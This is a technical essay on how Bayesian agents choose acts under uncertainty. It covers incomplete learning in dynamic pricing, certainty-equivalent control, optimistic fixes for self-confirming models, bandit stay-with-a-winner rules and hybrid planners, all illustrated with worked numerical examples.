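The posterior-mode seller never charges 6.25, because that price is not the best under either curve. Suppose it breaks the initial tie in favour of the steep curve and charges 5. If the flat curve is true, it sells an average of 4 units a week instead of the 5 that the steep curve predicts, and after about two weeks on average the flat curve becomes more probable. The seller then charges 12.5, where a typical week multiplies the odds on the flat curve by about 23. Chance can mislead it for a while, but the curves predict different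 sales at every price it charges, so it learns which one is true. Averaged over the two curves, it earns 0.94 less in the first week than it would at 6.25, and 4.69 more every week once it knows the true curve.

The averaging seller can also get stuck when its initial belief is not exactly one half. If it gives the steep curve a probability of 60 per cent, it charges 5.88, a price at which the two curves' predictions differ by only 0.29 units. The closer its belief comes to one half, the less it learns from each week's sales. Loertscher and McLennan call this process a "stochastic ratchet effect" in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (2020). If one week's sales halve the distance between the belief and one half, and another week's increase it by half, the distance ends up at three quarters of what it was. Near one half, this seller's distance shrinks by about a fifth in a typical week.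 With much less noise, below a standard deviation of about 0.54, the distance would tend to grow instead, and only a seller that started at exactly one half would stay there.

### What a test is worth

The seller's mistake is to ignore what it could learn from the sales at a given price. A mixture agent would also consider charging 2.5 for a week as a test, then charging the best price for whichever curve looks more probable. At 2.5, expected sales are 7.5 under one curve and 4.5 under the other, a difference of three standard deviations, so the seller would pick the right curve 93 per cent of the time.

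The test week brings in 15 on average, which is 8.44 less than a week at 6.25. Each later week brings in 26.91, which is 3.48 more than a week at 6.25. The plan therefore earns more than charging 6.25 throughout if at least three weeks follow the test, and about 14 per cent more over 100 weeks. Unlike an agent with a dogmatic prior, the seller does not expect disaster from trying a different price.

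Nine weeks at 5 would provide the same evidence as one week at 2.5, at the same total cost, because the strength of the evidence and the cost both grow with the square of the distance from 6.25. A week at 10 would be as good a test as a week at 2.5. So when a patient seller thinks the two curves are equally likely, it is indifferent between a price below 6.25 and one equally far above it. As the flat curve becomes more probable, the optimal price jumps from below 6.25 to above it without passing through 6.25. Loertscher and McLennan expect such jumps whenever the discount factor is close to 1, because a patient agent generally does badly with an act that reveals almost nothing.

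Patience also determines whether even a small test is worthwhile. Charging x more or less than 6.25 lowers average revenue by 0.6x². But 6.25 earns 23.44 under either curve, so any shift in belief makes another price better on average. For small x, switching to that price gains about 0.42x² in each later week. Both amounts are proportional to x², so making the test smaller doesn't increase the gain relative to the loss.

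If the seller also counts what it will learn from later prices, staying at 6.25 can be optimal only if its weekly discount factor γ satisfies

γ ≤ 9σ² / (25 + 9σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The limit is 0.26 for σ = 1 and 0.59 for σ = 2. A seller that cares much about next month would not stay at 6.25 in either case, but noisier sales can keep a more patient seller there.

### When the optimal seller also stops learning

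Economists have long asked whether a seller that follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the demand curve eventually. They usually assume an infinite future with geometric discounting, so the optimal seller is a mixture agent. Michael Rothschild gave the first answer in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which treats each price as the lever of a slot machine. If the seller chooses from a finite set of prices, the optimal policy can stop testing before it finds the best one, as the mixture agent did with the risky act. Loertscher and McLennan point out that this can happen because, when prices are separate, each test may cost at least some fixed amount.

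A seller that can charge any price within a range can run tests that sacrifice as little profit as it likes, but it still may not learn the demand curve. In *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, McLennan (1984) considered a seller that quotes a price to each customer, who either buys one unit or leaves. There are two possible linear demand curves, which cross at a price between their respective optimal prices. McLennan showed that for some pairs of curves and discount factors below some positive limit, the seller's optimal price can converge to the price where the curves cross. The seller then never learns which curve is true, even though it fully accounts for the value of learning when it sets prices.

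Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, treated the question more generally. Under broad conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but the optimal policy leads them to the truth in only some cases. Loertscher and McLennan later extended the incomplete-learning result to any finite number of hypotheses, again for small enough positive discount factors.

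These results are about impatience and don't justify frozen-belief averaging, which stays at 6.25 however patient the seller is. An impatient seller that stops learning is also making the best choice by its own standard, because the revenue it gives up would come too late to matter much.

Loertscher and McLennan count conditions to work out how often one should expect to find an act that reveals nothing. With two hypotheses and two possible outcomes, such as "buys" and "leaves", a price is uninformative if both hypotheses give the same chance of a sale. That is one equation, and two demand curves that cross satisfy it at the crossing point. With three outcomes there are two equations and still only one price to adjust, so a solution would normally be a coincidence.

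The weekly seller can observe many different sales figures, and 6.25 is uninformative only because the noise is the same under both curves. If sales varied more under the flat curve, the seller could eventually tell the curves apart by the spread of sales, even at 6.25. An act can also become uninformative through repetition. Loertscher and McLennan give the example of an act that the law has long required the agent to repeat. The remaining hypotheses all predict the same results for that act, so repeating it teaches the agent almost nothing more.

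### Keeping away from the uninformative price

In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study how a seller fares when it ignores the value of learning, and how to fix its policy. They became interested in the problem through consumer lending, where a lender quotes an interest rate to one applicant after another. They call frozen-belief averaging the myopic Bayesian policy and report that companies commonly use variants of it.

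In Harrison and colleagues' main example, the chance that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 for the first curve and 1.33 for the second, and the curves cross at a price of 1, where each gives a 50 per cent chance of a sale. The myopic seller charges 1 when it gives the second curve a probability of two thirds. Harrison and colleagues prove that for linear curves, this probability can approach two thirds from either side but can never move past it.

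Suppose the seller starts with a probability of one half for the second curve. Its belief must end at either two thirds, where it gets stuck, or zero, because it can't get past two thirds to reach 1. Under Bayes' rule, the average belief an agent expects to hold later equals its present belief. The chance of ending at two thirds must therefore be three quarters, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The seller always gets stuck if the second curve is true, and half the time if the first is true.

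Harrison and colleagues measure regret as the expected profit a seller loses by not knowing the demand curve, expressed as the number of customers who would bring in that much profit. In simulations, the myopic seller had lost about 14.5 customers' worth of profit after 250 sales attempts and 27.4 after 500. This loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers.

The myopic policy doesn't always fail. In another example with two S-shaped curves, average profit has one peak at a low price and another at a high price. As the seller's belief changes, the other peak becomes the higher one, and the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. This jump skips the uninformative price, 0.95, so the seller learns quickly, and the policy's regret levels off at about 3.8 customers. The policy can stop learning only if the myopic price equals the uninformative price at some belief. Harrison and colleagues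 found such a belief in most of the examples they tried.

Their simplest repair is to have the seller charge the price that is best on average among those at least δ away from the uninformative price. The two curves differ by at least some fixed amount at every remaining price, so the average probability of the false curve falls exponentially and the regret never exceeds a constant. The table shows the simulated regret for the two linear curves.

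| Minimum distance from a price of 1 | After 10 customers | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

A larger distance costs slightly more at first but saves much more later. Alternatively, the seller can leave prices unconstrained but charge a fixed test price whenever its belief is close to two thirds. The best version charged 0.5 whenever the belief was within 0.3 of two thirds, and over 2,000 customers it lost only as much profit as 4.1 customers would bring. The test price must be informative, and with an uninformative test price of 1 the loss rose to the profit from 144 customers.

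Harrison and colleagues conclude that computing the exactly optimal policy has little practical value. This is convincing for two demand curves, but they also say that the price constraint has no obvious extension to more hypotheses. With many curves, a price may help the seller tell some pairs apart but not others. In *Bayesian Dithering for Learning*, Huh, Kim and Lin (2019) instead choose prices partly at random, which also works for a seller with several products.

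### Wrong estimates and the right control law

In the same decades, control engineers studied the similar problem of controlling a machine without knowing its exact properties. In a method called certainty equivalence, the engineer estimates the properties from the data, acts as if the estimate were true, and then estimates again. If the estimate is the hypothesis under which the data are most probable, a posterior-mode agent with equal priors would do the same.

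A self-tuning regulator works this way. It is meant to keep some output, such as the moisture of paper, as steady as possible. Åström and Wittenmark's *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (1973) proves that if the regulator's estimates converge, the regulator ends up with the control law that an engineer who knew the machine would choose. Åström and Wittenmark call this somewhat surprising, because the estimates are biased.

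The scalar example in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) helps to explain how wrong estimates can lead to the right law. Let x be the output's distance from its target and u the correction that the regulator applies. The next distance is

a · x + b · u + noise

where a and b are unknown. If only steadiness matters, the best law is u = −(a/b) · x, which cancels everything except the noise. Suppose that a is really 1 and b is 0.5, but the regulator estimates 2 and 1. The ratio is the same, so it applies u = −2x, which is the best law. Its model predicts that only noise will remain, and that is what it observes, so the estimates never improve and never need to. Like the grasping robot, the regulator needs to know only what determines its act.

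In this example, an estimate that fits the data produced by acting on it must have the right ratio. The regulator always picks the correction that, under its model, will leave only noise. If the ratio were wrong, some of the old distance would remain, and the data would not fit the model.

This no longer holds once the regulator must also limit the size of its corrections. Suppose it minimizes the average of x² + u². For the true machine, the best law is about u = −0.78x. Suppose the regulator also considers a false model with a = 1.59 and b = 1, for which the best law is about u = −1.18x. Under that law, the true machine keeps 1 − 0.5 × 1.18 = 0.41 of each distance, and the false model predicts the same fraction, 1.59 − 1.18 = 0.41. If the regulator starts with the false model, its observations will always match the model's predictions, but the average of x² + u² will be about 12 per cent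 higher than necessary.

Vignola and colleagues turn the difference between these two cases into a general condition. Some errors in the estimates don't show up in data collected under the best law, and the condition requires that none of these errors noticeably worsen the performance of the law the engineer would choose. If the condition holds and the controller starts with a law that keeps the machine stable, certainty-equivalent control with a short period of initial experiments has an expected total regret over T steps that grows at most as the square of log T. Near a system where the condition fails, no method can guarantee growth slower than √T. When a run lengthens from 10,000 to a million steps, √T grows tenfold, while the square of log T slightly more than doubles.

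### The false model that confirms itself

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, showed that the regulator's problem is a general one. Their controller has a finite list of models, one of which is true, and a control law for each. At each step it uses the law for the model that makes the data so far most probable. They prove that the chosen model converges to one that correctly predicts what happens under the law paired with it. That model may be wrong about what happens under every other law, so the controller may never find a better law.

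The weekly seller can run into the same problem with different hypotheses. Suppose the flat curve is true and the seller's other hypothesis is a decoy curve, 8 − 0.8p. The best price for the decoy is 5, where both curves predict sales of 4. If the decoy starts as the more probable hypothesis, the posterior-mode seller charges 5 and sees exactly the sales it expects. It earns 20 a week forever, when it could earn 31.25.

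Frozen-belief averaging does better here. With equal probabilities, the seller charges 6.5, where the curves predict sales of 2.8 and 3.7, and so learns that the flat curve is true. Acting on the most probable curve was better in the original example because of where the two curves happened to cross. With other curves, either rule can lead the seller to settle on a price that doesn't reveal which curve is true.

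Petr Mandl showed in a 1974 paper that certainty equivalence always finds the truth if any two models make different predictions for every act in every state. This condition is very restrictive. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that even a machine with two levers violates it, because pulling one lever gives no information about the other.

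They also explain why a self-confirming false model never overestimates the best achievable reward. Such a model correctly predicts the reward from its own best policy, and that reward can't exceed what the best policy for the true environment would earn. The decoy, for example, predicts at most 20 when the flat curve allows 31.25.

In 1982, P. R. Kumar and Arthur Becker used this fact to design a repair. Their controller picks the model with the highest value of

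(probability of the data under the model) × (best reward under the model)^α(t)

The exponent α(t) has to grow without limit so that it eventually outweighs any fixed advantage of a false model. It also has to grow more slowly than the time t, so that accumulating evidence can still outweigh it.

Suppose the seller's past data favour the decoy by 100 to 1. While the seller charges 5, new sales don't change this ratio. The flat curve's best revenue is 1.5625 times the decoy's, so with α(t) = √t, the flat curve overtakes the decoy in week 107. The seller then charges 12.5, where the decoy predicts no sales and the flat curve predicts 2.5, and soon finds out which is true. Optimistic agents act on the most rewarding hypothesis still possible. This seller also favours more rewarding hypotheses, but weighs how well each one fits the data. Mete, Singh and colleagues prove that regret for a version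 of this method grows only as log T in environments with finitely many states, provided that every policy eventually reaches every state.

### Adding optimism or a bonus for uncertainty

Current learning agents can have the same problem. Many train a neural network to model the environment from their own experience and then train a policy on imagined runs inside that model. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that this is much like certainty equivalence. They adapt Kumar and Becker's repair by adding a term to the model's training that makes imagined events with high rewards slightly more probable. The method doesn't require an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

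They added this term to DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this type. On a set of Atari games with limited practice, its mean score rose from 97 to 153 per cent of the human level, although a few games can have a large effect on this mean. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the modified agent scored nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million steps.

Another approach keeps the averaged model and adds a bonus for acts whose results are uncertain. Suppose the weekly seller with the steep and flat curves adds to each price's average revenue a bonus equal to the standard deviation of expected sales across its hypotheses. When its belief is one half, a price x away from 6.25 earns a bonus of 0.4x and loses 0.6x² in average revenue. The total is highest at x = 1/3, so the seller charges about 5.92 or 6.58 and starts to learn. Even a tiny bonus moves the seller off 6.25, because close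 to that price the bonus grows in proportion to the distance and the loss only in proportion to its square. But if the bonus does not shrink as time runs out, the seller would give up revenue for information even in its last week.

*EUBRL* plans with the averaged model but replaces the usual sum with a weighted average:

(1 − u) · estimated reward + u · uncertainty bonus

Here u is the agent's uncertainty about an act, as a fraction of the maximum uncertainty. When the agent knows little about an act, it therefore gives little weight to its estimate of the reward, which is probably unreliable, and seeks information instead. As it learns, it gives more weight to the reward and less to information.

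For environments with finitely many states and acts, *EUBRL* proves that regret grows roughly as √T, which is nearly as slow as any method can guarantee. The proof covers priors under which the uncertainty about an act falls in proportion to 1/√n after n tries. The weekly seller's prior doesn't qualify, because the two curves give the same demand at a price of 6.25, so the seller has no uncertainty about that price even before trying it.

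## Averaging until the first failure

*EUBRL* shifts gradually from seeking information to collecting reward. An agent can also change strategy all at once, when its act first fails. A simple rule of this kind has three steps:

1. The agent takes the act that the mixture agent would take.
2. As long as the act succeeds, the agent repeats it without planning again.
3. After the first failure, the agent updates its probabilities and becomes a posterior-mode agent.

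This hybrid is built from known results about averaging, committing and repeated success. It can't earn more on average than the mixture agent, because no policy can, but it might earn as much with far less planning.

### One general act and ten special ones

An agent considers ten environments. E1 has probability 0.19 and each of the others has probability 0.09. The agent can take a general act that works in almost all of them, or a special act that works in only one.

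| Act | Reward | Average in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| General act | 8 in E1 to E9, −20 in E10 | 5.48 |
| Special act 1 | 10 in E1, −20 elsewhere | −14.3 |
| Any other special act | 10 in its own environment, −20 elsewhere | −17.3 |

The general act has an expected payoff of 0.91 × 8 − 0.09 × 20 = 5.48, and special act 1 has an expected payoff of 0.19 × 10 − 0.81 × 20 = −14.3. E1 is more than twice as probable as any other environment, but a posterior-mode agent, which acts on E1, fails with probability 0.81.

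The mixture agent starts with the general act however long the run is. In a long run, the act is also a useful test, because it settles whether the tenth environment is the true one and gives up only 2 in each of the other nine.

If the general act fails, only E10 is left, so the agent switches to special act 10 and earns 10 in every later round. Averaging over the one remaining environment would lead to the same choice.

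If the general act pays 8, the agent can rule out only E10. The probability of E1 rises to 0.19/0.91, or 20.9 per cent, and E2 to E9 have 9.9 per cent each. Compared with the general act, special act 1 would now gain 2 if E1 is true and lose 28 otherwise, so the switch-over point is 28/30, or 93.3 per cent. The agent learns nothing from further successes, so its probabilities stay the same.

It could still look for the right special act by trying them in order of probability and keeping the first one that pays. Each failed try leaves it 30 behind an agent that already earns 10 a round. The average number of failures is

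(0.09/0.91) × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 3.56

With n rounds left, the search therefore earns 10n − 106.8 on average, and the general act earns 8n. The search is better only if n is above 53.4, so at least 54 rounds must be left. A shorter plan, which tries special act 1 once and then goes back to the general act, also first beats repeating the general act at 54 rounds. At 53 it falls short by 0.02. With 53 or fewer rounds left, the best policy is to repeat the general act and never find out which of the nine environments is real.

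The table gives average total rewards for whole runs.

| Rounds | Hybrid | Posterior-mode agent | Mixture agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | −14.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 79.1 | −21.5 | 79.1 |
| 54 | 439.0 | 418.5 | 439.0 |
| 100 | 815.3 | 878.5 | 898.3 |

In runs of up to 54 rounds, the hybrid does exactly what the mixture agent does. In longer runs it keeps collecting 8 when it should be searching, and from 66 rounds on even the posterior-mode agent earns more. The hybrid would match the mixture agent at every length if it planned again after each success. It would then start the search itself when enough rounds were left, and after the first failed try the posterior-mode agent would continue in the same order. But the hybrid was meant to avoid this repeated planning.

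### What the rule needs

The hybrid works in the shorter runs because of four features of the example:

1. A success gives the agent no reason to change its act.
2. The agent survives the first failure, and the failure is diagnostic, meaning that it rules out most of the hypotheses under which the act should have worked.
3. The posterior mode is then more probable than the switch-over point.
4. Planning with the mixture costs more than planning with one hypothesis.

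If planning took no computation, there would be no reason to use anything but the mixture agent. But suppose a failure leaves one hypothesis with a probability of 97 per cent and a hundred others sharing the remaining 3 per cent. An agent that keeps averaging must plan for all 101 hypotheses, and the most it can gain over committing to the most probable one is 3 per cent of the range of possible values. Committing is then a sensible way to save computation, as long as that range doesn't include a catastrophe.

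### Staying with a winner

The best support for repeating a successful act comes from the two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers whose payout rates the agent doesn't know. Statisticians have long used it to model clinical trials, where the levers are two treatments and each round is one patient. Under the "stay-with-a-winner" rule, if a lever was the best choice and it pays, the agent should pull it again.

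Clayton and Berry's *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits* credits Bradt, Johnson and Karlin with proving the rule in 1956 for a machine with one known payout rate. Berry's *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* (1972) proved it for two unknown rates that are independent, so that a result from one lever gives no information about the other. Jacko's *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) gives a precise version, in which the lever that has just paid is the only optimal choice in the next round. This is less obvious than it sounds, because one fewer round remains after the success, so anything the agent might learn from the lever is worth less than before.

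Clayton and Berry also consider rewards of any size when one lever's average is known. They prove that the agent should stay with the unknown lever if its reward is at least as large as a certain cutoff. The cutoff depends on the agent's beliefs and the number of rounds left, so a hybrid with one fixed definition of success is already an approximation.

No similar rule requires the agent to switch after a failure. Suppose a standard treatment cures 20 per cent of patients and a doctor considers every cure rate for a new one equally likely. After one failure, the doctor should still expect the new treatment to cure a third of patients, so it remains the better choice even if only one more patient will be treated. Berry (1976) points out in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials* that, in a long enough trial, the best procedure can continue with an experimental treatment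 through any number of failures in a row. The hybrid's switch after one failure must therefore be justified each time by how much that failure rules out.

Staying with a winner can also be wrong when the levers are linked. In this example the agent has two pulls.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80% of the time | 90% of the time |
| B | 0.5 | 20% of the time | never |

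Starting on the left is best, with an average total of 1.02 payouts against 0.995 for starting on the right. If the left lever pays, the probability of A rises to 0.8. The right lever then has a 72 per cent chance of paying and the left 68 per cent, so the agent should switch. If the left lever doesn't pay, the probability of A falls to 0.2. The right lever then has an 18 per cent chance and the left 32 per cent, so the agent should stay on the left. According to Berry's 1976 report, Bradt, Johnson and Karlin had already found a case like this, where the only optimal procedure switches after a win and stays after a loss.

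Both levers in the example pay more often under A, so their payout rates are positively correlated. *Stay-with-a-Winner Rule for Dependent Bernoulli Bandits* (Samaranayake, 1992) shows that the rule holds for two negatively correlated levers and for some positively correlated ones. The agent's acts are also linked in the ten environments, since each environment fixes the rewards of all eleven acts. There too, the mixture agent abandons a winner when 54 or more rounds are left.

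The timing of that search fits another result about known and unknown levers. Once it is right to pull the known lever, it is right to keep pulling it, so any testing should come at the beginning. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) extends this rule to many ways of weighting later rewards. After its first success, the general act is like a known lever with a reward of 8, and waiting only leaves fewer rounds in which to benefit from a discovery.

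### When committing is right from the start

In some problems the agent does not need to average first. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two treatments cures 75 per cent of patients and the other 25 per cent, but not which is which. Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, proves that the doctor should always use the treatment that is more likely to be the better one. This works because a wrong choice loses exactly as much as a right choice gains, so the doctor should switch once the probability that the current treatment is better falls below 50 per cent, and because the doctor learns equally much from either treatment.

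If the doctor starts with no preference, this rule means using the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures. One early failure makes the doctor switch, but one failure after three successes does not. Berry calculates that over 100 patients the rule cures 74.0 per cent on average, one percentage point less than if the doctor had known which treatment was better. On average, about 98 of the patients get the better treatment.

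A rule that reacts to every failure does much worse. In 1952 Herbert Robbins proposed that the agent stay with a treatment after each success and switch after each failure. With these two treatments, the better one is given to an average of four patients in a row and the worse one to one and a third. In the long run a quarter of patients get the worse treatment, and the cure rate is 62.5 per cent. Marvin Zelen's 1969 variant follows Robbins's rule for a fixed number of patients and then settles on the treatment that looks better. With 100 patients, settling after 14 works best here and cures 72.6 per cent.

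Settling too early hurts performance when the agent knows less about the possible rates. Jacko calculated exactly how a range of rules performed in trials of 120 to 2,400 patients, with cure rates such as 30 and 50 per cent. Frozen-belief averaging was one of three rules that did worse than almost all the others, because it often stuck with the worse treatment. The optimal policy also commits in the end, but gradually. According to an account by F. P. Kelly that Jacko cites, when future rewards are discounted, an agent following the optimal policy at first favours the lever with the fewest failures, then moves further and further away from that rule, and finally pulls one lever forever.

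### When a failure is only bad luck

Noise can make the hybrid switch for no reason. Suppose that in E1 to E9 the general act has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that loses 20, while in E10 it still always fails. The act's average in E1 to E9 drops to 5.2.

A failure in the first round is still good evidence for E10. It raises the probability of E10 from 9 to 49.7 per cent, above the switch-over point between the general act and special act 10, which is now 45.7 per cent. A failure after even one success is no evidence for E10, because the success has already ruled it out. The hybrid still switches. Its posterior mode is then E1, at 20.9 per cent, and it begins to try the special acts one after another. With ten rounds left, this search averages −6.8, while ignoring the accidental failure and repeating the general act would bring 52.

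The obvious repair is to base the decision to commit on the probabilities instead of the first failure. The agent keeps averaging until the most probable hypothesis passes the switch-over point, which may take one failure, several or none. In a noiseless example like the original one, the two rules coincide. The repair also matters after the switch, because an agent that abandons a hypothesis only when it is refuted outright can get stuck on a false one, as the MDL agent did when Aslanides tested it with an unreliable dispenser.

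Delayed results cause a different problem, because the hybrid may repeat the same mistake many times before its first failure is reported. In Berry's example with the two treatments, if the trial has 200 patients and each result arrives only after another 100 have started treatment, the best procedure cures 62.0 per cent of patients, compared with 74.5 per cent if results arrive at once.

### When the first failure is the last

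Suppose next that a failed special act ends all reward. With n rounds left, trying special act 1 after a first success brings at most 0.209 × 10n, or 2.09n, while the general act brings 8n. A longer run doesn't help, because both amounts grow in proportion to n. The agent would need to be at least 80 per cent sure of E1 before trying special act 1, so it stays with the general act throughout.

If instead the general act's failure in E10 ends all reward and a failed special act loses only 20, the hybrid has a 9 per cent chance of losing everything in the first round, and committing afterwards cannot help. With 27 or more rounds, it is then better to begin with special act 10. That act averages −17.3 in the first round, but if it fails, the agent can rule out E10 and use the general act safely from then on. The mixture agent finds this plan because it considers what each act would reveal. The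 hybrid also begins with special act 10 if it copies the mixture agent's first act, but after the expected failure it commits and tries special act 1, when it should use the general act.

Berry and Viscusi (1981), in *Bernoulli two-armed bandits with geometric termination*, study machines where the first failure ends the game. Staying on a winner is still optimal for independent machines, and also for linked ones if the payoff comes only at the end. *Maximizing the length of a success run for many armed bandits* (1983) shows that for independent machines, under certain conditions on discounting, some optimal strategy chooses one machine at the start and never switches.

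Berry and Viscusi also find that knowing more about a machine makes it less attractive. A machine that works half the time and one that is equally likely to work always or never both have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on the first trial. The chance of succeeding on all of the first ten is about one in a thousand for the first machine and still 50 per cent for the second. If the first failure ends the trials, an agent should prefer the second machine, which it knows less about, because a single success would show that the machine is reliable.

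### When the mode after the failure is uncertain or wrong

A failure can rule out most hypotheses and still leave two that are equally probable. Suppose the general act fails in both E9 and E10, and a repair act yields 6 in either of them. After a failure, each environment has a probability of one half. The posterior-mode agent then tries one of the two special acts, which yields an average of −5 in the next round, instead of taking the certain 6 from the repair act. A special act has the higher expected yield only when its environment is more than 86.7 per cent probable.

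With m rounds left, committing to one special act and switching to the other if it fails earns 10m − 15, while the repair act earns 6m. Committing is worse with three rounds or fewer and better with four or more. As in the example with two possible worlds, acting on the most probable hypothesis, even when it is uncertain, does little harm if the agent has time to use what it learns. If a failed special act ends all reward, the repair act is better however many rounds are left.

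Each time the agent acts on a wrong hypothesis and fails, it takes one more loss but refutes that hypothesis, so in a noiseless world the number of these losses is limited by the number of hypotheses. The agent can lose more when a wrong hypothesis succeeds. Suppose that what the agent calls E10 is really two environments, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03. Special act 10 yields 10 in both, but another act yields 14 in the less probable one and loses 20 in the more probable one. After the general act fails, the hybrid takes special act 10, gets the 10 it expects and never tries the other act. The mixture agent would try it if more than 15 rounds were left, since compared with special act 10 it gains 4 a round with probability one third and loses 30 once with probability two thirds.

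The seller with the decoy demand curve has the same problem. Averaging before the first failure doesn't prevent it, because it starts after the agent has committed.

### Holding one hypothesis until it fails

Psychologists have studied a related rule in people (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014, *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*). The learner holds a single hypothesis, initially drawn at random from the prior, keeps it while the evidence fits, and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior.

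Many learners who each keep a hypothesis until it is refuted, and then draw another from the posterior, together hold hypotheses in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. Suppose they draw their first hypotheses from the ten environments, then learn that E10 is false. The 19 per cent who hold E1 keep it. The 9 per cent who hold E10 draw again from the posterior, and 20.9 per cent of those pick E1, which adds 1.9 per cent of all learners. The total holding E1 is then 20.9 per cent, equal to its posterior probability.

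With noisy evidence, the learner keeps its hypothesis with a probability equal to the chance the hypothesis gave to what happened. If h is a hypothesis with prior P(h) that gives the observation a probability p(h), and Z is the average of p over the prior, then the share of learners who hold h afterwards is

P(h) · p(h) + (1 − Z) · P(h) · p(h) / Z = P(h) · p(h) / Z

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. The learner saves effort because it needs the posterior only when it gives up a hypothesis.

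Bonawitz and colleagues tested this on adults and preschool children. In one experiment, 37 children aged four and five and 60 adults guessed how red and yellow blocks would light each other up when they touched. There were 16 possible rules, and one demonstration ruled out 12 of them. Two further experiments used three kinds of block, which set off a machine on five, three or one out of six tries, and the participants had to work out which kind a colourless block was. They made a new guess after each piece of evidence, so the researchers could see whether each person's guesses depended on their previous ones. Both age groups' behaviour was consistent with win-stay, lose-sample.

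These results support the idea that people keep a working hypothesis until something contradicts it. They provide little evidence about averaging before the first failure, because the participants were predicting what blocks would do and risked nothing by being wrong. Used to choose acts, the rule has the same weakness as Thompson sampling. An agent that drew one of the ten environments from the prior and took that environment's special act would average −16.7 in the first round, even less than the posterior-mode agent.

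Bonawitz and colleagues review older experiments on how children respond to failures when rewards are noisy. In a 1964 study, only one of three knobs gave marbles, and it did so on about two thirds of turns. Children aged three to five mostly kept to one choice even after it failed, which earns the most marbles if the knob is the right one. Children aged seven to fifteen were more likely to switch after a failure. In a 1963 study with two hiding places, three-year-olds stayed after a win and moved after a loss even when the prize tended to change sides. Five-year-olds followed this pattern more when the prize tended to stay in the same place. People evidently have to adapt the habit of switching at the first failure to the task.

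*Infra Bayesian haggling*, a post about agents that must reach agreements with each other, proposes a version of the optimistic agent's rule. If several unrefuted hypotheses tie for the highest reward, the agent draws one of them according to the prior. In the example, the highest reward is 10 a round in all ten environments, so this agent would also start with a randomly drawn special act and average −16.7.

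All these rules assume that the agent can find or sample a good replacement when its hypothesis fails, which is much harder with billions of hypotheses than with ten. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (1992) analyses a forecaster that can look at only two models at a time. In each period it draws an alternative to its current model, compares their posterior probabilities and keeps the more probable one. Laskey proves that if the list of models is finite and the search returns to each of them infinitely often, the forecaster's predictions become arbitrarily close to those of the full mixture with high probability.

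The search can be slow, as Laskey acknowledges. If the general act fails and the agent draws alternatives at random from the ten environments, it takes ten draws on average to reach E10. For each comparison, the agent must also work out how well the new model would have predicted everything it has seen, which requires a complete memory of the past. Laskey suggests a version that compares the two models only on data that arrive after the agent draws the alternative. But such an agent can drop the right model for one that happens to predict well for a while, so this version must also assume that models that fit now fitted in the past. And since the theorem is about forecasts of events that the agent doesn't influence, it doesn't protect against a model that the agent's own acts keep confirming.

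### Planners that commit first

Robot planners often reverse the hybrid's order, committing to assumptions at the start and returning to probabilities only when in doubt. An extreme case is FF-Replan, which won the probabilistic track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. It plans as if every act had a fixed result, carries out the plan, and plans again when the result is different. This is very fast and works well when mistakes are easy to undo. But the planner ignores the chance of other results, so it will cross a rotten bridge to save a few steps even if it couldn't recover from a fall.

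Göbelbecker, Gretton and Dearden, in *A Switching Planner for Combined Task and Observation Planning*, describe a more careful system from 2011, for a robot that searches a building for objects. It works in three stages:

1. A fast planner fills the gaps in the robot's knowledge with assumptions, such as that the cornflakes are on the kitchen bench. It scores a plan by the total reward multiplied by the probability that all the assumptions hold.
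2. The robot carries out the plan until it reaches an act whose outcome is less than 95 per cent certain. It then switches to a slower planner that reasons with probabilities, but only about a small problem built around the doubtful assumptions.
3. When the slower planner has confirmed or rejected an assumption, the robot returns to the fast one with its updated beliefs.

The fast planner multiplies a plan's payoff by the probability that its assumptions are true, whereas a posterior-mode agent assumes whatever is most probable. In the ten-environment example, the planner would score special act 1 at 0.19 × 10 = 1.9. It would score a plan that assumed only that E10 is false at 0.91 × 8 = 7.28, so it would choose the general act. This scoring leaves out the loss of 20 when an assumption turns out to be false.

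The slower planner gets a small artificial reward for judging an assumption correctly and a penalty for judging it wrongly. For an assumption with probability ρ, the penalty for wrongly confirming it is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the reward. If the probability is 80 per cent, the penalty is four times the reward. By the switch-over formula, confirming the assumption is then worthwhile only if its probability rises above its current 80 per cent. The robot can therefore expect to gain from a judgement only if it first collects evidence.

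Göbelbecker and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes and offices with three to six rooms. The largest had more than 10³⁶ possible states, far too many for a planner that considers them all. They compared the system with a simpler version that, when uncertain, made one informative observation and then returned to the fast planner. The slower planner helped little when the sensors were reliable, but became more useful as they got worse. Giving it a more detailed problem raised the success rate, most clearly in the harder tasks, but planning time also rose steeply.

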